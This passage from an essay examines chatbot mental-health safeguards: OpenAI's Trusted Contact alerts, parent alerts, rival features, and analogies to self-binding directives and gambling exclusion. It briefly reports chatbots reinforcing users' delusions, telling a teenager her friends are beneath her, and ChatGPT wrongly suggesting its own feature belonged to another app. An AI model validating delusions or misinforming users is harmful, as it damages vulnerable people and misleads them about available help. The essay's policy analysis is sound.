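4. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify his contact. It encourages him to get in touch with that person himself and suggests ways to begin.
5. Specially trained people review the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice. It does not include any of the conversation.

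The fourth step makes the feature more respectful than a secret report would be. OpenAI's help page promises that no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will hear nothing unless the user gets this notice. Human review should also prevent some of the false alarms that a purely automatic check would send.

The May announcement describes the trigger as talk of self-harm, while the help page uses "suicide" throughout. If reviewers follow the help page's wording, the feature may not cover someone who harms herself without wanting to die. The feature works only on personal accounts, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that it did not yet work in voice conversations.

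OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate, although both warn that an alert may not reflect what the person is feeling. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many people have a contact, how many alerts OpenAI has sent, or how many alerts reached someone who could help.

Other large companies have taken different approaches. Google announced a quicker route from its Gemini chatbot to crisis support (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*), which KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes as directing users to a hotline. Meta is building a way to contact the emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests an imminent risk of suicide (Meta, 2026, *Alerting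 Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*). Meta already made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Because users wouldn't have to sign up, Meta's plan would reach people who have told nobody, but only when they seem in immediate danger, and they wouldn't have chosen who comes.

### What the alert leaves out

Trusted Contact would not have helped Allan Brooks if he never spoke of harming himself. It also does not cover a user who stays up every night with a companion chatbot, or one like Martin who is drifting away from his friends. The feature does not detect signs of mania, delusion or psychosis, which Futurism had asked about before the launch.

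It was reasonable for OpenAI to start with suicide. Most people would want a friend to know if they were in danger of killing themselves, and the friend would need no further explanation. To send an alert about a delusion, OpenAI would have to tell Brooks's brother that it thought Brooks's mathematics was false. If it sent an alert about a user's religion or politics and was wrong, it would be insulting the user to someone they know. An alert about dependence would be even vaguer.

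A user could avoid this problem by choosing the trigger himself, as Dutch patients do when they describe the circumstances in which they should be treated. He might ask the company to tell his brother if he spends more than six hours a day with the chatbot for five days in a row. A computer can count hours without judging whether his ideas are true. Under that rule, Brooks's brother could have been alerted within the first week or so, though he would have learned only that Brooks was busy with something.

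Estrangement is harder to address this way, because the contact may be the person the user is turning against. If Brisson's uncle had named his sister as his contact, he could have removed her in a minute. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* mentions that a removed contact receives a brief notification, which might have worried her. But a user also has to remove and re-invite a contact to correct a phone number, so the notice often isn't a sign of estrangement.

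### When the later self says no

The arrangements described so far differ most in what happens if the person changes his mind.

| Arrangement | What the person agrees to | If he later objects |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch self-binding directive | Treatment against his will in circumstances he has described | He cannot revoke it in those circumstances, though doctors still need legal authorisation |
| Gamstop | No online gambling with participating operators for a chosen period | He must wait until the period ends, then ask for access |
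| Trusted Contact | An alert to one person after a serious concern about suicide | He removes the contact in the settings |

Gamstop's exclusions don't end automatically. Gambling Commission figures include people whose minimum period is over but who have not asked to end the ban. Australia's scheme is looser. Of the 65,430 people who had registered by 30 June 2026, 25,270 had finished their exclusion or cancelled it early, according to ACMA's *BetStop*.

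The case for holding someone to an earlier promise is strongest in bipolar disorder because the patient has usually been both well and ill and can compare the two. After an episode, she can also say whether others were right to hold her to the promise. Even so, in the survey that Gergel and colleagues analysed, 40% of those who rejected self-binding defended the validity of their thinking when unwell. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises the related difficulty that such contracts usually take effect when the patient is probably still legally competent.

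Martin is competent, and he had never lived with a chatbot when he made his imaginary promise to Tom. I think the promise entitles Tom to visit once and remind him of it, even if that annoys Martin, but not to force him to go anywhere. Brooks's brother already had good reason to interrupt him, and an earlier promise from Brooks would have strengthened it.

OpenAI could make trusted contacts a little harder to remove, in the spirit of Gamstop, by letting users choose when they name a contact whether a later removal takes effect at once or after three days. A contact who has accepted the role and asks OpenAI's support staff to be removed may already wait up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. The delay should be optional for users, because a woman who named her husband before he became controlling needs to be able to remove him immediately.

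### Who signs up?

People can enrol only if they know about the feature. NPR's reporter uses ChatGPT, but it had never mentioned Trusted Contact to her. Her colleague Megan Lim signed up as a new user, and the app offered her a choice of voices but didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Raila said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal and in great distress. That is a very bad time to have to make a careful decision. In the French trial, information without a person to help led to few directives, even among patients who had recently been through a forced admission.

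A user must also suspect he will need help. Futurism suggested the feature could be especially useful to people with a diagnosed mental illness who know that heavy chatbot use could harm them. John Jacquez, a 34-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder who is suing OpenAI, told Futurism that he "never would've touched" ChatGPT if he had known it could reinforce delusions. But Brooks had no such history and no reason to expect trouble when he asked about pi.

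The user must also want somebody else to know, but Futurism points out that some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to tell anyone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken of their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to accept a chatbot's suggestion. Many believe they are a burden to others.

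To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 300 of 1,000 users at serious risk have already told someone close to them, and 20% of those 300 have enrolled. Of the 700 who have told nobody, 2% have enrolled. That gives 60 people with a contact in the first group and 14 in the second, so even a perfect detector could send alerts about only 74 of the 1,000. Most of those alerts would go to people who already knew something, but they would still be useful, since a friend may know that someone has been suicidal without knowing that they are having a bad night.

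Enrolment needn't be so lopsided. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. If everyone had to answer a question about it at sign-up, much as dental patients are asked for an emergency contact, naming a contact would reveal nothing about a person's state of mind. If that raised enrolment in the second group from 2% to 10%, 70 of its members would have a contact instead of 14.

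Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts, and they said it would help to choose a contact in advance "while they were thinking clearly". They were already attending peer support groups, so they had overcome the reluctance that Lockman describes. To use the feature, people also need someone to name, and a user who turned to a chatbot for lack of anyone else may not have such a person.

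### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of alerts that OpenAI already offered to parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* explains that parents can link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, and receive alerts about high-risk chats without full access to the transcripts. In July 2026, Meta announced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, sent when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A dedicated AI system flags the chats, and for now staff review each flagged chat before an alert goes out.

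These alerts rest on a parent's responsibility for a child, and Mill, who exempted children from his rule, would not have objected in principle. Companies can therefore act on weaker evidence. Meta alerts the parent even if a teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will have no real cause. OpenAI sends its adult alert only when reviewers decide that the conversation may indicate a serious concern.

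Teenagers don't choose who receives the alert, though. An adult can name an aunt instead of a violent father, but a supervising parent gets the alert even if he contributes to the distress. Some teenagers will learn to tell the chatbot less, as some adults would. Parents also have to turn supervision on, so the alerts don't cover families where nobody thought to do so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it "may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" when a teenager talks about suicide and the parents can't be reached. Calling authorities or alerting parents about suicide would still miss more common harms, such as a chatbot telling a fifteen-year-old every night that her friends are beneath her.

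### Help that discloses less

Some arrangements would not involve reporting anything to anyone else. On his first evening with the chatbot, Martin could write a few questions, such as how many Thursdays he had spent at the quiz that month and when he last drove Tom to dialysis, and record his answers. A month later he would see the same questions again, next to his old answers. He would not have to rely on his memory of how he used to live, and memory is where people's comparisons over time go wrong. The questions would also come from Martin's values, so nobody could accuse Tom of imposing his own.

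Martin could ignore the questions or ask the chatbot to explain why they no longer matter, so they should arrive by email, not in the chat. He can't use them to tell whether the chatbot caused any change. A monthly schedule would have been too slow for Brooks, who had written to the National Security Agency by the ninth day.

When a user shares a conversation with a friend, the friend sees only what the user picks. Brooks shared his with four friends, and they were impressed. Sharing would work better if the user and friend agreed beforehand when to do it, for example before the user spends a large sum, leaves a job or breaks with somebody. The friend could then try the opposite story on a chatbot. Martin might show Tom the exchange about his friends' pity before giving up the quiz. But Martin would have to be willing to let Tom see what he had said about him, and he could still leave out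 the worst parts.

Relatives could also go to the company. Gambling offers a model, because in some places a family member can start an exclusion without the gambler's agreement. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* describes such bans as a response when relatives or operators notice problem gambling or high losses. What relatives and companies know would complement each other with chatbots too, since Tom knows how Martin has changed and the company can see what the chatbot has been telling him.

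A relative's report would also make an automatic check far more reliable. Suppose one in five users reported by relatives is psychotic or manic, and the company's check catches 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 1,000 reported users, it would flag 180 who are ill and 8 who are not, so 96% of the flags would be right, compared with 6% when the same check covers all users. The real figure would be lower than 96%, because people whose relatives are worried tend to behave oddly even when they are well.

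The husband with the bank card could also write in, so the company should never tell a relative what it found, or even whether the person has an account. It could limit itself to mild responses, such as making the chatbot less agreeable, which do little harm if the report is malicious. But it would still be reading someone's conversations on another person's word. If it told the user why, he would probably guess who had written, and they might quarrel. Otherwise, it would be watching him in secret.

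Advance consent could ease that last difficulty. A user could name one person whose worries the company may act on. This would be Trusted Contact in reverse, because the friend would contact the company. The user would know from the start that this might happen. The woman could name her sister, so a letter from her husband would not give anyone access to her conversations.
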